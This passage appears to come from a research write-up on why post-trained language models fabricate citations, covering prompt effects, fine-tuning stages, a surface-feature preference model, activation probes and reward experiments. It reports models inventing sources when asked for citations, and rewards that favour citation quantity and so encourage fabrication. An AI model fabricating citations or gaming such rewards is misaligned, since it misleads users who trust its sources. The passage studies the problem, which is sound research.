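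Changing only the prompt had a clearer effect. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the share of post-trained models' answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for an equally long answer without mentioning sources gave a rate about 28 points lower than asking for citations. Because the models and questions were the same, lack of knowledge can't explain the increase by itself. When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than citing incorrectly, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%.

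Instruction following could still explain these results. A model that has learned to do what users ask will supply citations on request, even if it has to invent them. The timing fits fairly well, since most of the rise had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high after preference training, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

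Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features, such as the number of citations and how plausible the authors' names looked. It preferred the final model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs. When the two answers had the same number of citations, the figure dropped to 52%, which Naboulsi takes as evidence that quantity drives the preference. But 856 of those 904 pairs were ties, and the final model won 38 of the other 48, so plausible-looking details may matter too. The experiment shows what a careless reward could encourage, but it doesn't show what the developers of these models actually rewarded.

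These rates are approximate. The automatic judge caught 78% of the fabrications that Naboulsi found by hand, and 78% of the citations it flagged as fabricated were in fact fabricated. Under the originally registered procedure, which accepted some unreliable confirmations, the rate after asking for citations was 57.2% instead of 73.7%, still a large increase.

Evidence from inside models also fits both explanations. Naboulsi trained a classifier on the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter model to tell fabricated citations from real ones. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 89% of the time. The activations therefore carry information that training could use, although this doesn't show that the model knows which citations are fake. The *Baichuan-M3* team compared its model's false claims with what the model appeared to know and found that 44.9% were consistent with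 its internal knowledge. The team describes the model's false claims as mostly honest errors, but 44.9% is less than half.

To show that a reward causes fabrication, an experiment has to change the reward while keeping the starting model and prompts the same. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* did this for factual claims. Training Qwen3-8B on a judge's score made hallucinations more common, while training on VeriScore made them much rarer. Both runs started with the same knowledge, so the reward accounts for much of the difference in what the models asserted. A similar test for citations would train two copies of one model, rewarding one for the number of sources it cites and the other only for citing sources that exist.
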